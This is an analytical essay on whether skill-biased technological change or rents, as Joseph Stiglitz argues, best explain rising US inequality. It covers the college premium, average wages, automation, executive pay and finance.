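# Joseph Stiglitz's case against skill-biased technological change as the main cause of inequality

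## Two explanations of rising inequality: technology and rents

Incomes in the United States have grown more unequal since about 1980, and economists disagree about why. Many attribute the rise mainly to skill-biased technological change, which is technological change that increases demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. They argue that computers and other new equipment raised demand for educated workers faster than colleges turned out graduates, so educated workers' pay rose relative to everyone else's. Joseph Stiglitz, a Columbia University economist who shared the 2001 Nobel memorial prize in economics, thinks technology played a smaller part. In his book *The Price of Inequality* (2012), he attributes much of the rise to monopoly, weaker unions and laws that favour people who are already rich.

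Several kinds of inequality rose over these years. One is the college premium, the percentage by which college graduates' wages exceed those of workers with only a high school education. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, found that graduates' wages rose about 12 percent relative to those of high-school graduates between 1979 and 1987. The share of income going to the very top also grew. Stiglitz (2015), in *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, cites figures showing that wealth in the United States rose from 399 percent of national income in 1970 to 456 percent in 2010. A theory of why graduates earn more than non-graduates need not explain why a few graduates earn a hundred times more than the rest, or why wealth grew faster than income.

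The cause matters because the remedies differ. If graduates are scarce, the obvious thing is to educate more people. If high incomes come from monopoly or from lenient financial rules, more college places will leave those incomes about where they were, and governments should look to competition law, union rights, financial regulation and taxes. Stiglitz thinks that measures of this sort can raise output too. In The Inequality Podcast's *Joseph Stiglitz Transcript* (2026) he rejects the old view that a country must give up economic performance to get more equality, and his counterexample is antitrust law, which he expects to improve both. (The camps do overlap in practice. He also wants better public education.)

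### The race between education and technology

The technological explanation has a precise form. Let H/L be the ratio of graduates to non-graduates in the workforce. Then

log college premium = (1/σ) × (D − log(H/L))

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the ratio of college graduates' wages to high-school graduates' wages. A premium of 50 percent means a ratio of 1.5, which has a log of about 0.41. D is the relative demand for college graduates. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers swap one group for the other. If σ is 1.4, a 1 percent rise in college graduates' relative wage leads employers to want 1.4 percent fewer of them per high-school graduate. The premium rises with demand for college graduates and falls with their supply.

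Suppose that σ is 1.4 and that H/L doubles, which adds 0.69 to its logarithm. If demand did not change, the log premium would fall by 0.69/1.4, or about 0.50, and graduates who had earned 60 percent more than high-school workers would now earn slightly less than them. Now suppose that the log premium rose by 0.10 instead. For the equation to hold, D must have risen by 1.4 × 0.10 + 0.69, or about 0.83. This is roughly what happened in the United States. Graduates became far more plentiful and their relative pay still rose, so something must have greatly raised the demand for them.

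Katz and Murphy estimated the equation on surveys of about 1.4 million American workers. They counted workers as "college equivalents" or "high school equivalents", with a worker who had some college counting as 0.29 of a college equivalent and 0.69 of a high school equivalent. Assuming that demand grew steadily, they estimated σ at about 1.41. The supply of college equivalents relative to high school equivalents grew by about 4.5 percent a year on average. It grew slowly in the 1960s, fast in the 1970s and slowly again in the 1980s, while the premium rose, fell and rose again. Steady growth in demand and uneven growth in supply thus reproduce most of the premium's rises and falls, though Katz and Murphy were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 yearly observations that are not independent of one another.

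Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz applied the same reasoning to a century, using the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's metaphor of a race between education and technology. In *The Race between Education and Technology*, a working paper that preceded their 2008 book of the same name, Goldin and Katz (2007) attribute much of the narrowing of educational wage gaps from 1915 to 1980 to the spread of high schools. They consider slower growth in the supply of college-educated workers from about 1980 a major reason for the surge in the college premium up to 2005. They add that institutions also mattered at times, especially in the 1940s and the late 1970s.

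In this account, technology kept favouring the skilled after about 1980, much as it had before, but education fell behind. The thesis is therefore partly about public policy. In *What Does Human Capital Do?*, a review of the 2008 book, Acemoglu and Autor (2012) count among the book's core arguments that American educational institutions have decayed and that reform and reinvestment can repair them. Stiglitz sometimes treats technology and politics as rival causes, but in this version of the technological explanation, a failure of schooling accounts for much of the rise in inequality.

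### What the demand term contains

Economists infer D from wages and supply rather than observing it, assuming that employers pay each group what its work adds to output. Given a value for σ, D is whatever makes the equation balance. If non-graduates' pay drops because unions lose members or the minimum wage falls behind prices, an economist using the equation will record the drop as a rise in the demand for graduates.

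Katz and Murphy list the decline of unions, changing norms about pay, the eroding minimum wage and the trade deficits of the 1980s as rival causes. They also tried to measure demand directly, by following the movement of employment toward industries and occupations that use many graduates. These shifts explain about one third of the trend in demand implied by their equation. Most of the rest must have happened within industries and occupations. Katz and Murphy say the shifts there are "likely to reflect" skill-biased technological change, which is a reasonable guess about the part of the trend that their measurements leave unexplained.

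Fukui (2026), in the lecture slides *Technological Change and Income Inequality*, openly teaches the inference as reverse-engineering and compares it with the way economists calculate the part of output growth that capital and labour do not explain. Applied to American wages from 1962 to 2017, the method yields a sharp rise in the productivity of more educated groups and a sharp fall in that of less educated groups. It is hard to name a technology that made people with a high school education worse at their jobs for half a century. But the method would show the same fall if these workers had lost bargaining power, the ability of workers or employers to obtain a larger share of what they jointly produce.

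Still, the worked example shows how far this objection can go. Suppose that weaker unions and a lower minimum wage caused the whole rise of 0.10 in the log premium. Demand must then have risen by 0.69 instead of 0.83, since without it the doubling of graduates would have cut the premium. To dispense with growing demand altogether, these institutions would have to have pushed the log premium up by about 0.60, which means multiplying the ratio of graduate to non-graduate pay by 1.8. That is a lot to ask of them. The burden is lighter if employers can swap workers more easily. With σ = 2.9, the value that Acemoglu and Autor obtain when they extend the data to 2008, the push would have to be about 0.34, a multiple of 1.4. So there is good reason to doubt the size of the technological effect that the equation yields, and much less reason to deny that employers came to want more graduates. (Why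 they did is a separate question, because trade and changes in what people buy move D too.)

Some evidence for skill-biased technological change does not depend on a remainder. Fukui presents a 2015 study of Norway by Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad. Broadband internet reached some Norwegian municipalities years before others because of public funding and planning. Its arrival raised the hourly wages of college-educated workers by about 2 percent and lowered those of the least educated by about 1 percent. The study shows that skill-biased technological change exists, but it covers one technology over seven years and cannot settle how much of four decades of American inequality has the same origin.

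### Rents and the rules that create them

The supply-and-demand equation rests on marginal productivity theory, which holds that under competition each worker and each unit of capital earns what it adds to output. An employer who pays a worker less than that will lose the worker to a rival, and one who pays more will lose money. If the theory is right, a large income is evidence of a large contribution. Stiglitz disputes the technological explanation fundamentally because he does not think this theory describes real markets.

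Stiglitz argues that the theory of skill-biased technological change leaves out rent, which in economics means income above what is needed to bring a worker, an asset or a firm into use. An engineer who would take a job for $90,000 and gets $120,000 earns a rent of $30,000. The whole return to a bare plot of land is rent, because the plot would be there whatever its owner received. A monopolist's extra profit is also rent, and it comes from market power, a firm's ability to set prices above, or wages below, the competitive level. Rent-seeking means gaining income by taking a larger share of existing wealth instead of creating new wealth. Rent can arise without rent-seeking, as when a city grows up around somebody's field. The distinction matters for assigning blame but less for tax policy, since a government can tax the field's owner without reducing the amount of land.

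Stiglitz sets out the general argument in chapters 2 and 3 of *The Price of Inequality*. Chapter 2, on rent-seeking, starts by observing that economic laws are the same everywhere, but the American degree of inequality, especially at the top, is not. He writes that market forces contributed to this inequality but did not act alone. Governments decide how strictly to enforce competition law, what a patent covers, the terms on which companies may drill on public land, and whether a public health programme may bargain over drug prices. (The 2003 law that added drug coverage to Medicare, the American health insurance for the elderly, barred the programme from bargaining.) Each decision can create a rent for somebody. The people who collect the rents then have the money and the motive to influence the next decision through lobbying, campaign donations and the appointment of friendly regulators,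 so unequal incomes and favourable rules reinforce each other.

In his interview with The Inequality Podcast, Stiglitz gives student loans as an example of the circle. Banks obtained partial government guarantees for these loans, and then a law that stops borrowers from shedding the debt in bankruptcy, as they could with a loan for a yacht.

In Chapter 3, on markets, Stiglitz addresses skill-biased technological change by name. He accepts that new machines raised demand for people with the skills to use them and displaced other workers. But he argues that politics shapes the effects of such forces through union law, corporate governance, trade agreements and the amount a state spends on its public universities. This account of how technological change leads to a particular distribution of income is compatible with much of what Goldin and Katz say.

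The comparison between countries is the weaker part of the case, at least for graduates' pay. Countries share technologies, but their supplies of graduates have grown at different speeds, and the equation already allows for that. Acemoglu and Autor report that careful studies confirm the equation's explanatory power in other industrial countries, most notably the United Kingdom and Canada. The comparison has more force for the incomes of the top 1 percent, which the equation does not cover.

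In a May 2015 paper, Stiglitz added an argument from national accounts. Between 1970 and 2010, Americans' net saving was about 5.2 percent of national income a year. With wealth at four times income, that saving would make wealth grow by 1.3 percent a year, while income grew by 2.8 percent. Wealth should therefore have shrunk relative to income by about 1.5 percent a year, but it grew. Stiglitz calls the difference that saving cannot explain the "wealth residual". He attributes it to a rise in the market value of rents on land, rents on intellectual property, and what he calls exploitation rents, such as those from monopoly. When a monopoly becomes stronger, its owner becomes wealthier even if the economy has no more machines than before.

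The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the wealth residual has the same weakness as D. It is what remains after a subtraction, so it can include the effects of causes other than the one Stiglitz favours. He allows that some of the increase may be a bubble, and that easy credit can raise the price of land and other assets that people pledge as collateral. Much of the increase is in real estate, where gains can be called rents but are harder to attribute to monopolists and lobbyists.

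### What Stiglitz rejects and what he grants

In the same paper, in his most exact statement on technology, Stiglitz argues that the timing of changes in labour's share of income, and the more recent fall in the wages even of relatively skilled workers, are evidence against skill bias as the "major or at least sole explanation" of changes in the income distribution. This wording covers two quite different claims. Hardly anyone thinks skill bias is the sole explanation; Goldin and Katz do not. The claim that it is not even the major one is strong, and his other arguments depend on it, including his result that skill-biased progress in a competitive economy should, under stated conditions, raise the average wage. In 2016 he explicitly granted that the supply of skill and the demand for it play an important role.

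In the 2015 paper, Stiglitz also suggests that some innovations may have made it easier for firms to exploit their market power. Technology would then raise inequality through rents, without changing the demand for skill.

Stiglitz kept this position in his later writing but varied the emphasis. His journal article *The Origins of Inequality, and Policies to Contain It* (2015) treats the distribution of income as a balance between centrifugal forces, which pull incomes apart, and centripetal forces, which draw them together. In lecture slides, Stiglitz (2018) presents inequality as the result of either the ordinary workings of a competitive economy, including skill-biased technological change, or a rewriting of the rules that gave firms more market power. This is a starker choice than his 2016 concession would suggest. In *People, Power, and Profits* (2019), he made market power central and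 distinguished the wealth that people create from the wealth that they extract from others. A book named after the 2015 article, published by Oxford University Press in 2025, collects his theoretical and policy writings on inequality from nearly six decades.

Talking about that book on The Inequality Podcast, he said the growth of monopoly, the weakening of unions, globalisation and the Reagan-era tax cuts had upset the balance. He also conceded that some of the pressure toward inequality comes less from public policy than from the changing structure and technology of the economy. He said big industrial companies used to narrow the gaps between their workers' wages, but this effect weakens as work moves to services, care and knowledge, where the units of production are smaller.

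## The pay of college graduates and the average wage

If technology keeps raising the demand for graduates, their pay should keep rising. Stiglitz objects that even relatively skilled workers have lost pay in recent years, but a long record of wages counts against this objection. In his 2015 paper, he relies on two critiques of the technological explanation: a 2002 article by the economists David Card and John DiNardo, and *Don't Blame the Robots*, a 2013 working paper by Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt.

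### Computers and the timing of inequality

Card and DiNardo pointed out that wage inequality levelled off in the 1990s, although computers kept spreading through workplaces. They also found that skill bias could not account for changes in the pay gaps by sex, race and age. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt added that wage inequality grew most between 1979 and 1982, which is too early for the personal computer to explain (IBM launched its PC in August 1981). The wage gap between workers in the middle (the 50th percentile) and workers near the bottom (the 10th) stopped widening in about 1987. It should have kept growing if employers had been paying ever more for skill of every kind.

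The early dates count against computers as the cause more than against the supply-and-demand account as a whole, which also relies on the slowdown in the supply of graduates. Autor (2014), in *Skills, education, and the rise of earnings inequality*, puts figures on that slowdown. Graduates' share of all hours worked in the United States rose by 0.87 percentage points a year up to 1982 and by 0.47 points a year for the next two decades. But a slowdown that began in 1982 cannot explain a jump that began in 1979. (Among young men the supply of graduates relative to high-school workers had already stopped rising in 1974, which helps a little.)

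Autor and others dealt with the 1990s by changing the theory. In the revised version, computers replace people in routine work such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, which used to pay middling wages. They make managers and lawyers more productive, and they leave cleaners and cooks mostly alone. Jobs should then grow at the top and the bottom of the wage scale and shrink in the middle, a pattern that economists call job polarisation. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt looked for it in American household surveys. They found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, in decades when inequality fell as well as in decades when it rose. In the 2000s only low-wage occupations gained a larger share of jobs. Nor did the occupations that were adding jobs tend to be the ones where wages were rising. Autor later reached the same conclusion about the 2000s, as EPI's *Broadening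 Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States* reports. (EPI is the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank partly funded by unions.)

This is a serious problem for one account of how computers affected wages. It is less of a problem for technological explanations in general, and Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt allow that technology may still have caused the changes.

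### Graduates' pay since 1980

Stiglitz's point about skilled workers holds only for some years. Autor reports that the real hourly earnings of college-educated men working full time rose by 20 to 56 percent between 1980 and 2012, with the largest gains for those with postgraduate degrees. The college premium rose from 48 percent in 1981 to 90 percent in 2000 and 97 percent in 2005, then stopped rising.

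Autor attributes the halt largely to supply, because from 2004 new graduates entered the labour market faster than they had for decades. If he is right, the premium flattened because the supply of graduates caught up with demand, even though demand was still growing. He finds it puzzling, however, that demand seems to have grown more slowly from the early 1990s, just when computers were spreading fastest.

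The college premium has hardly changed since about 2005. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median full-time worker with a bachelor's degree earned $1,101 a week in 2014, 65 percent more than the $668 earned by the median worker with only a high school education. In 2024 the figures were $1,543 and $930, a difference of 66 percent. (Autor's percentages are higher because he compares averages, adjusts for experience and sex, and includes people with higher degrees.) After inflation, both groups' earnings rose between 5 and 6 percent over the ten years. A rising college premium has therefore contributed little to American inequality in this period, and Stiglitz has the stronger argument here.

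### Why the average wage should rise

Skill bias is a theory of relative pay, but Stiglitz's second argument is about the average wage. He considers the suggestion that some machines, such as robots, compete directly with workers and so push wages down. He replies that this may happen to unskilled workers, but somebody skilled has to manage the robots. Under standard assumptions, he argues, the gains of the skilled must outweigh the losses of the unskilled, so the average wage must rise.

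Let F be the economy's output, which depends on capital K and on two kinds of labour, with L workers in all. Assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output, and assume competition, so that marginal productivity theory holds. Write F_K for what one more unit of capital adds to output. Capital as a whole then earns K·F_K, and workers get everything else:

average wage = (F − K·F_K)/L

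Now add some capital. Output rises by F_K per unit, which increases what there is to share. Capital's income rises by F_K too, because there is more capital to pay, but it also changes by K·F_KK, where F_KK is the change in F_K as capital grows. The two F_K terms cancel:

change in the average wage per unit of capital = −K·F_KK/L

Each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so F_KK is negative and the whole expression is positive. More capital must therefore raise the average wage, even if one group's wages fall.

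To show that skill-biased progress raises total wages, Stiglitz must also assume that the return to capital, r, does not change. He proves the result by differentiation, but a quicker argument also works. Firms install machines until one more would add just r to output. This amount of capital maximises F − rK, which is output minus payments to capital, and total wages equal that maximum. Suppose a new technology lets firms produce more with the workers and machines they already have. Even if they bought no new machines, F would rise and rK would stay the same, leaving more for wages. Firms would then change their capital only if that left still more. Total wages must therefore rise, whichever workers the technology favours.

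In a simple example, an economy has 50 graduates and 100 non-graduates, and the owners of machines require a return of 10 percent a year. Firms can use large or small teams. A large team has one graduate, three non-graduates and $100,000 of machines, and produces $120,000 a year. A small team has one graduate, one non-graduate and $200,000 of machines, and produces $90,000 a year. After paying for its machines, a large team has $110,000 left for wages and a small one has $70,000. The large team's two additional non-graduates account for the $40,000 difference, so each non-graduate earns $20,000 and each graduate earns $50,000. With 25 teams of each kind, everybody has a job.

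Then somebody invents software that makes small teams more productive. With $300,000 of machines, a small team now produces $120,000 and has $90,000 left for wages. Large teams are as productive as before, but the two additional non-graduates in a large team now add only $20,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate's wage | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Non-graduate's wage | $20,000 | $10,000 |
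| Average wage | $30,000 | $33,333 |
| Median wage | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Output per worker | $35,000 | $40,000 |

The average wage in this economy rises by 11 percent although two thirds of the workers lose half their pay. So the result doesn't mean that the typical worker gains, and a stagnant median wage is no evidence against skill bias. The result also doesn't require wages to keep pace with productivity. Output per worker rises by 14 percent, faster than the average wage, even though nobody earns a rent.

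Both main assumptions matter. If employers had enough market power to keep a tenth of the new wage bill, the average wage would be back at $30,000. Stiglitz wants to infer that if technology improved and the average wage did not, somebody must have collected a rent. But the average wage would also be back at $30,000 under perfect competition if the owners of machines came to require a return of 15 percent instead of 10. Slow growth of capital can have a similar effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, find that automation may reduce wages when the stock of capital is fixed.

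Economists with no stake in Stiglitz's dispute have reached much the same result. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) show that under plausible assumptions new technology raises average wages if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data. A firm's cost of using a machine depends on the machine's price and the return its owner requires, so when machines get cheaper, more of the output is left for workers. In an earlier version, Caselli and Manning (2017) also required that the technology not weaken competition, which is the condition Stiglitz thinks has failed.

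### What happened to the average wage

The theorem is sound, so the argument depends on whether the average wage failed to rise. Stiglitz writes of "a stagnating or declining average wage rate during the past four decades". In a footnote, he says the real hourly earnings of production and non-supervisory workers have fallen by about 30 percent since 1990.

That figure is wrong. In the official series he cites, these workers earned about $10.20 an hour in 1990 and about $20.60 in 2014. Consumer prices rose by about 81 percent over that period, so real pay rose by roughly a tenth. If it had fallen by 30 percent, they would have earned about $13 an hour in 2014. In another footnote to the same paper, Stiglitz says only that their real wages have stagnated over forty years while average productivity doubled, which is much more accurate.

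Even the correct figure does not suit his purpose, because the theorem is about the mean wage of all workers, and this series leaves out managers and supervisors, as well as health insurance and other benefits. In official data that include all of these, real hourly compensation rose by roughly 40 percent between 1973 and 2014. Autor calculates that average household income, which also includes income from capital, rose by 20.2 percent between 1979 and 2012, but by only 3.5 percent for the bottom 99 percent of households.

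So theory and fact do not flatly contradict each other in the way Stiglitz describes. His weaker observation, that pay has lagged far behind productivity, is still interesting. EPI estimates that American productivity rose by about 80 percent between 1979 and 2024, while the hourly compensation of production and non-supervisory workers rose by a little under 30 percent. Part of that gap reflects pay moving toward managers and professionals, which skill bias could explain, and part reflects different price indices for output and for what workers buy. As the example shows, wages can also lag in a competitive market if firms use more capital per worker. To rule that out, Stiglitz needs his separate argument that productive capital grew more slowly than wealth.

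He also makes a better version of the wage argument, citing work by Olivier Giovannoni. He notes that the share of national income going to the wages of the bottom 99 percent of earners has fallen by more than 20 percent since about 1980, so their average wage has fallen by that much relative to average productivity. He concedes that skill bias might explain why the median worker's wage fell behind, but he does not think it explains why the average wage of the bottom 99 percent did.

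This point is strong only if it is fair to leave out the top 1 percent, because the theorem is about everyone's wages. If technology has made the highest earners' skills more valuable, their gains should be included, and the average wage did rise, as the theorem predicts. If their pay consists largely of rents, as Stiglitz believes, it should not count as wages. The average-wage argument therefore cannot be settled without knowing why top incomes rose.

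### How much schooling explains

Autor prefers to focus on the other 99 percent. He attributes about two thirds of the overall rise in the dispersion of American earnings between 1980 and 2005 to the higher premium for schooling, especially for college, based on Goldin and Katz's estimate of 60 to 70 percent. He also cites Thomas Lemieux, who calculated that higher returns to postsecondary education account for 55 percent of the rise in the variance of men's hourly wages between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s. Sergio Firpo and colleagues calculated that these returns account for just over 95 percent of the rise in the ratio of men's earnings at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th from 1984 to 2004.

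Autor imagines taking everything that the top 1 percent of households gained between 1979 and 2012 through their larger share of income and dividing it equally among the other 99 percent. Each household would get $7,107. Over the same years, the earnings gap between a typical couple with college degrees and a typical couple with high school diplomas grew by $27,951, four times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates his case, because the $7,107 is a payment to each household and the $27,951 is a difference between two households. If there were equal numbers of both kinds of couple, each graduate couple could undo the widening by giving about $14,000 to a high school couple. That is still twice $7,107, which supports Autor's view that the college premium matters more than the top 1 percent for most people's living standards.

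But Autor says only that schooling "proximately" accounts for the two thirds. Calculations of this kind take the wages people actually earned and estimate how much less unequal they would have become if the premium for schooling had not changed. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt object that such calculations cannot explain why the premium changed. Autor does not really disagree, since he lists the minimum wage, unions and trade among the causes of inequality and calls it "a vast overstatement" to credit market forces alone.

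### Unions and the minimum wage

The fall in less educated men's pay is hard to explain if technology simply made graduates more productive. Acemoglu and Autor concede that, in the basic supply-and-demand model, technological progress cannot easily lower the real earnings of less educated workers. Yet between 1980 and 2012, real earnings fell by 11 percent for men with only a high school diploma and by 22 percent for men who had not finished high school.

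Weaker unions are an obvious possible cause. Autor reports that the share of private-sector workers in unions fell from 24 percent in 1973 to 7 percent in 2011, and unions had won relatively generous pay for blue-collar workers in particular. The sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld estimated in 2011 that this decline explains about a third of the growth in hourly wage inequality among men between 1973 and 2007, and about a fifth among women. These estimates include unions' effect on the pay of non-members, which is harder to establish than their effect on members.

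The fall in the real minimum wage fits the timing of the early rise in inequality better than the spread of computers does. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 until 1990, and by 1989 inflation had reduced its real value to about a third below its 1979 level. In a 1996 study of the years 1979 to 1988, DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Lemieux attributed about a quarter of the rise in men's wage dispersion to the falling minimum, and somewhat more of the rise in women's. Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith later found a substantially smaller effect. The minimum wage also has little effect on the gap between the middle and the top of the wage distribution, which kept growing after the bottom had stabilised.

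These shares overlap with Autor's two thirds. When a high-school graduate loses a union wage, the loss raises the college premium, so the same dollars appear in both calculations. The percentages therefore should not be added together or subtracted from one another.

### Automation and the rents of workers

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a technological explanation for the falling pay of less educated men. In their models, automation takes over tasks that people used to do. The displaced workers then compete for the tasks that remain, and their real wages can fall even as output rises.

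In one test, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each local area's exposure to industrial robots from how far robots had penetrated each American industry and the area's mix of industries in 1970, before the robots came. In slides on this research, Acemoglu (2022) reports that wage losses in the more exposed areas were concentrated in the bottom 70 percent of the wage distribution, and that the effects were larger for workers without college degrees. The pattern persists when they leave out the most exposed areas, so the old industrial heartland does not account for it.

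Robots are only one kind of automation. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) compare demographic groups by how much they relied on routine work in industries that automated quickly. By Acemoglu's account, automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo also answer a common objection to the technological explanation, that productivity growth has been too slow for technology to have changed wages so much. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces raises productivity only a little, but the worker still loses the job.

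In a later paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo add rents to the account. Suppose a factory worker earns $26 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, so $6 of the wage is rent. A machine can do the job for $24 an hour. If the employer installs it, the employer saves $2 an hour and the worker, who takes the other job, loses $6, so together they are $4 an hour worse off. If the worker had earned $20 to begin with, the employer would not have bought the machine. Employers therefore have the most reason to automate jobs in which workers earn rents, and they will do so even when it wastes resources.

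In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo use American data from 1980 to 2016 to estimate that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups of workers, and that lost rents account for a fifth of that. Lost rents therefore explain about 10 percent of the total rise, and the rest of automation's effect explains about 42 percent. They also find that pay became more equal within the groups most exposed to automation, as one would expect if the members with the best-paid jobs lost the most. The waste offset between 60 and 90 percent of what automation would otherwise have added to productivity.

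This partly vindicates Stiglitz, since the labour market in these estimates is not the competitive one of marginal productivity theory, and rents shape who gains from technology. But these rents belonged to workers, who lost them to automation, while he writes mostly about rents that owners and executives gained through power and politics. The paper also weakens his second argument, because the average-wage result assumes that workers earn no rents. In the factory example, the return to capital does not change, yet total wages fall by $4 an hour even if competition forces the employer to pass its whole saving on to workers as lower prices. If the average wage had stagnated as Stiglitz believed, technology could still have been the cause.

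## The incomes of executives, bankers and firms with market power

Stiglitz's case is strongest for the top 1 percent. Most people in that group have degrees, as do most of the people just below them, so the college premium cannot by itself explain the gap between the two groups. Executives' relative pay also grew far more than graduates' did. Graduates' pay rose from about 1.5 to about 2 times that of high-school workers between 1981 and 2005, while the ratio of chief executives' pay to ordinary workers' pay rose about fifteenfold between 1965 and 2013.

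Facundo Alvaredo and colleagues report in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2013) that the top 1 percent's share of American pre-tax income rose from 9 percent in 1976 to 20 percent in 2011, while the share of the next 4 percent rose by only 3 percentage points. Stiglitz gives similar figures for the top 1 percent in his book chapter *Inequality and Economic Growth* (2016), 10 percent in 1980 and 20 percent in 2013. A technological explanation of these incomes has to include something besides employers' demand for graduates, such as a rising return to rare talent.

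### How much the top share rose

Both estimates come from tax returns, which leave out untaxed income and are affected by changes in tax law. In 1986 Congress cut the top personal tax rate below the corporate rate, and many business owners moved profits from corporate returns to their personal ones. Part of the jump in top incomes after 1986 is therefore income that would previously have been reported on corporate returns.

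Stiglitz answered this objection in 2015, pointing out that the share kept rising after Congress partly reversed the changes in 1993, and that other countries saw similar increases without such a reform. He adds that if the gains at the top were an illusion, American growth would have benefited almost nobody. This last argument fails if the untaxed income went to everybody else, and much of it did. The Congressional Budget Office counts health insurance and government transfers as income. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel report in the same symposium that, by its figures, the incomes of the bottom 90 percent grew by 1.1 percent a year between 1979 and 2007, against 0.2 percent in the tax data. The top 1 percent received 38 percent of all income growth, against 60 percent in the tax data.

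Gerald Auten and David Splinter, two government economists, went further in 2024. They estimated that the top 1 percent received about 14 percent of pre-tax income in 2019, and found that its share after taxes and transfers had hardly changed since the early 1960s. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman still put the pre-tax share near 20 percent. Much of the disagreement is about income hidden from the tax authorities. Auten and Splinter use random audits to estimate who hides it, and assign less of it to the top. Zucman and others have found that such audits miss much of the evasion by the very rich.

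Even on the lower estimate, the pre-tax share rose by several percentage points after 1980, and a theory of pay has to explain incomes before tax. But the claim that the share doubled is no longer settled.

### Executive pay and performance

In the 2016 chapter, Stiglitz reports that American chief executives earned about 20 times as much as average workers in 1965 and about 300 times as much in 2013. He doubts that any technology made executives so much more productive relative to their workers.

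The ratio is now slightly higher. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *CEO pay surged in 2025*, chief executives of the 350 largest American firms earned an average of $27.9 million in 2025, or 325 times a typical worker's pay. (An earlier edition gave a ratio of 281 for 2024. Executive pay rose by 14 percent in 2025, which is too little to explain the difference, so EPI has probably revised its series.) *S&P 500 CEO pay hits record $22.8 million* (Almazora 2026) reports a 21 percent rise in average pay at companies in the S&P 500 share index, using figures from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation. That average excludes Elon Musk. Novara Media's *CEO Income in US Hits 'Highest-Ever' Level* puts his 2025 pay from Tesla at $158.3 billion, 14 times the combined pay of all the other chief executives in the index.

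Stiglitz disputes that large pay packages are a fair reward for large results. He cites a 1990 study by Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy, which found that a chief executive gained only about $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained. This evidence is awkward for him because Jensen and Murphy studied the 1970s and 1980s, before most of the surge in pay, and concluded that the problem was more how boards paid executives, with too few shares, than how much. Boards then granted far more stock options, which tied pay more closely to the share price, and pay rose sharply.

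The evidence on those options supports Stiglitz more strongly. A sensible contract would reward an executive for beating rival firms, but an ordinary option pays out whenever the share price rises, so an oil executive profits when the price of oil rises. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that executives' pay responded as much to this kind of luck as to performance. Bivens and Mishel cite another study in which none of 375 chief executives' contracts stopped the executive from hedging away the options' risk. Such hedging removes the incentive that supposedly justified the options.

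American executives also earn about twice as much as their counterparts in other rich countries. Nuno Fernandes and colleagues found that the difference is still 88 percent after allowing for the size and performance of the firm, and 31 percent after also allowing for who owns its shares and sits on its board. They regard the smaller figure as the fair comparison. Bivens and Mishel object that lax boards may cause the high pay, in which case adjusting for differences in boards removes the effect in dispute. They are right that the 31 percent doesn't measure excess pay, but the drop from 88 percent doesn't show that boards were lax. Part of the drop is due to large institutional shareholders, who may demand riskier pay and therefore have to offer more of it.

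### Bankers

Stiglitz's chapter cites Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef's estimate that pay in finance was about 40 percent too high. Bivens and Mishel attribute a more modest conclusion to Philippon and Reshef, that rents make up 30 to 50 percent of the premium for working in finance. If a banker earns $150,000 and could earn $100,000 in another industry, an excess of 40 percent over the outside wage would be $40,000, while 30 to 50 percent of the $50,000 premium would be $15,000 to $25,000.

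The history of the premium supports some role for rents. Bivens and Mishel calculate that average pay in finance never exceeded 1.1 times average pay elsewhere between 1952 and 1982, but reached 1.83 times by 2007. Differences in education and experience account for only part of the increase. Philippon and Reshef found that relative pay in finance has risen when governments loosened financial regulation and fallen when they tightened it. Deregulation can also raise the demand for skilled bankers, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the extra pay was rent.

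A better reason to suspect rents is that bankers can profit from risks that other people bear. If creditors expect the government to rescue a large bank, they lend to it cheaply, which benefits the bank more as it takes more risk. The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers made hundreds of millions of dollars from 2000 to 2008, even after subtracting their losses when the firms collapsed.

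### Talent or rent-seeking

In *Defending the One Percent*, his contribution to the symposium, the Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw wrote that Stiglitz's *The Price of Inequality* relies "more on exhortation and anecdote than on systematic evidence". He saw no good reason to believe that the rich seek rents more than they did in the 1970s, when their share of income was much smaller. He preferred Goldin and Katz's explanation, a race between education and technology, though he acknowledged that they do not study the top 1 percent in particular. He argued that the top 1 percent's share of income and the college premium were unlikely to have entirely different causes, since both fell and later rose.

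The top income share and the college premium have continued to move roughly in parallel, since neither has risen much since the mid-2000s. But the common cause could be political, because unions shrank and Congress cut top tax rates in the years when both were rising. The top share also follows the stock market. It fell from 23.5 percent in 2007 to 18.1 percent in 2009, while the college premium had no comparable drop. Mankiw himself makes an exception for some of finance, writing that when a high-frequency trader reacts to news a fraction of a second before a competitor, the reward may well exceed the social value of the trade.

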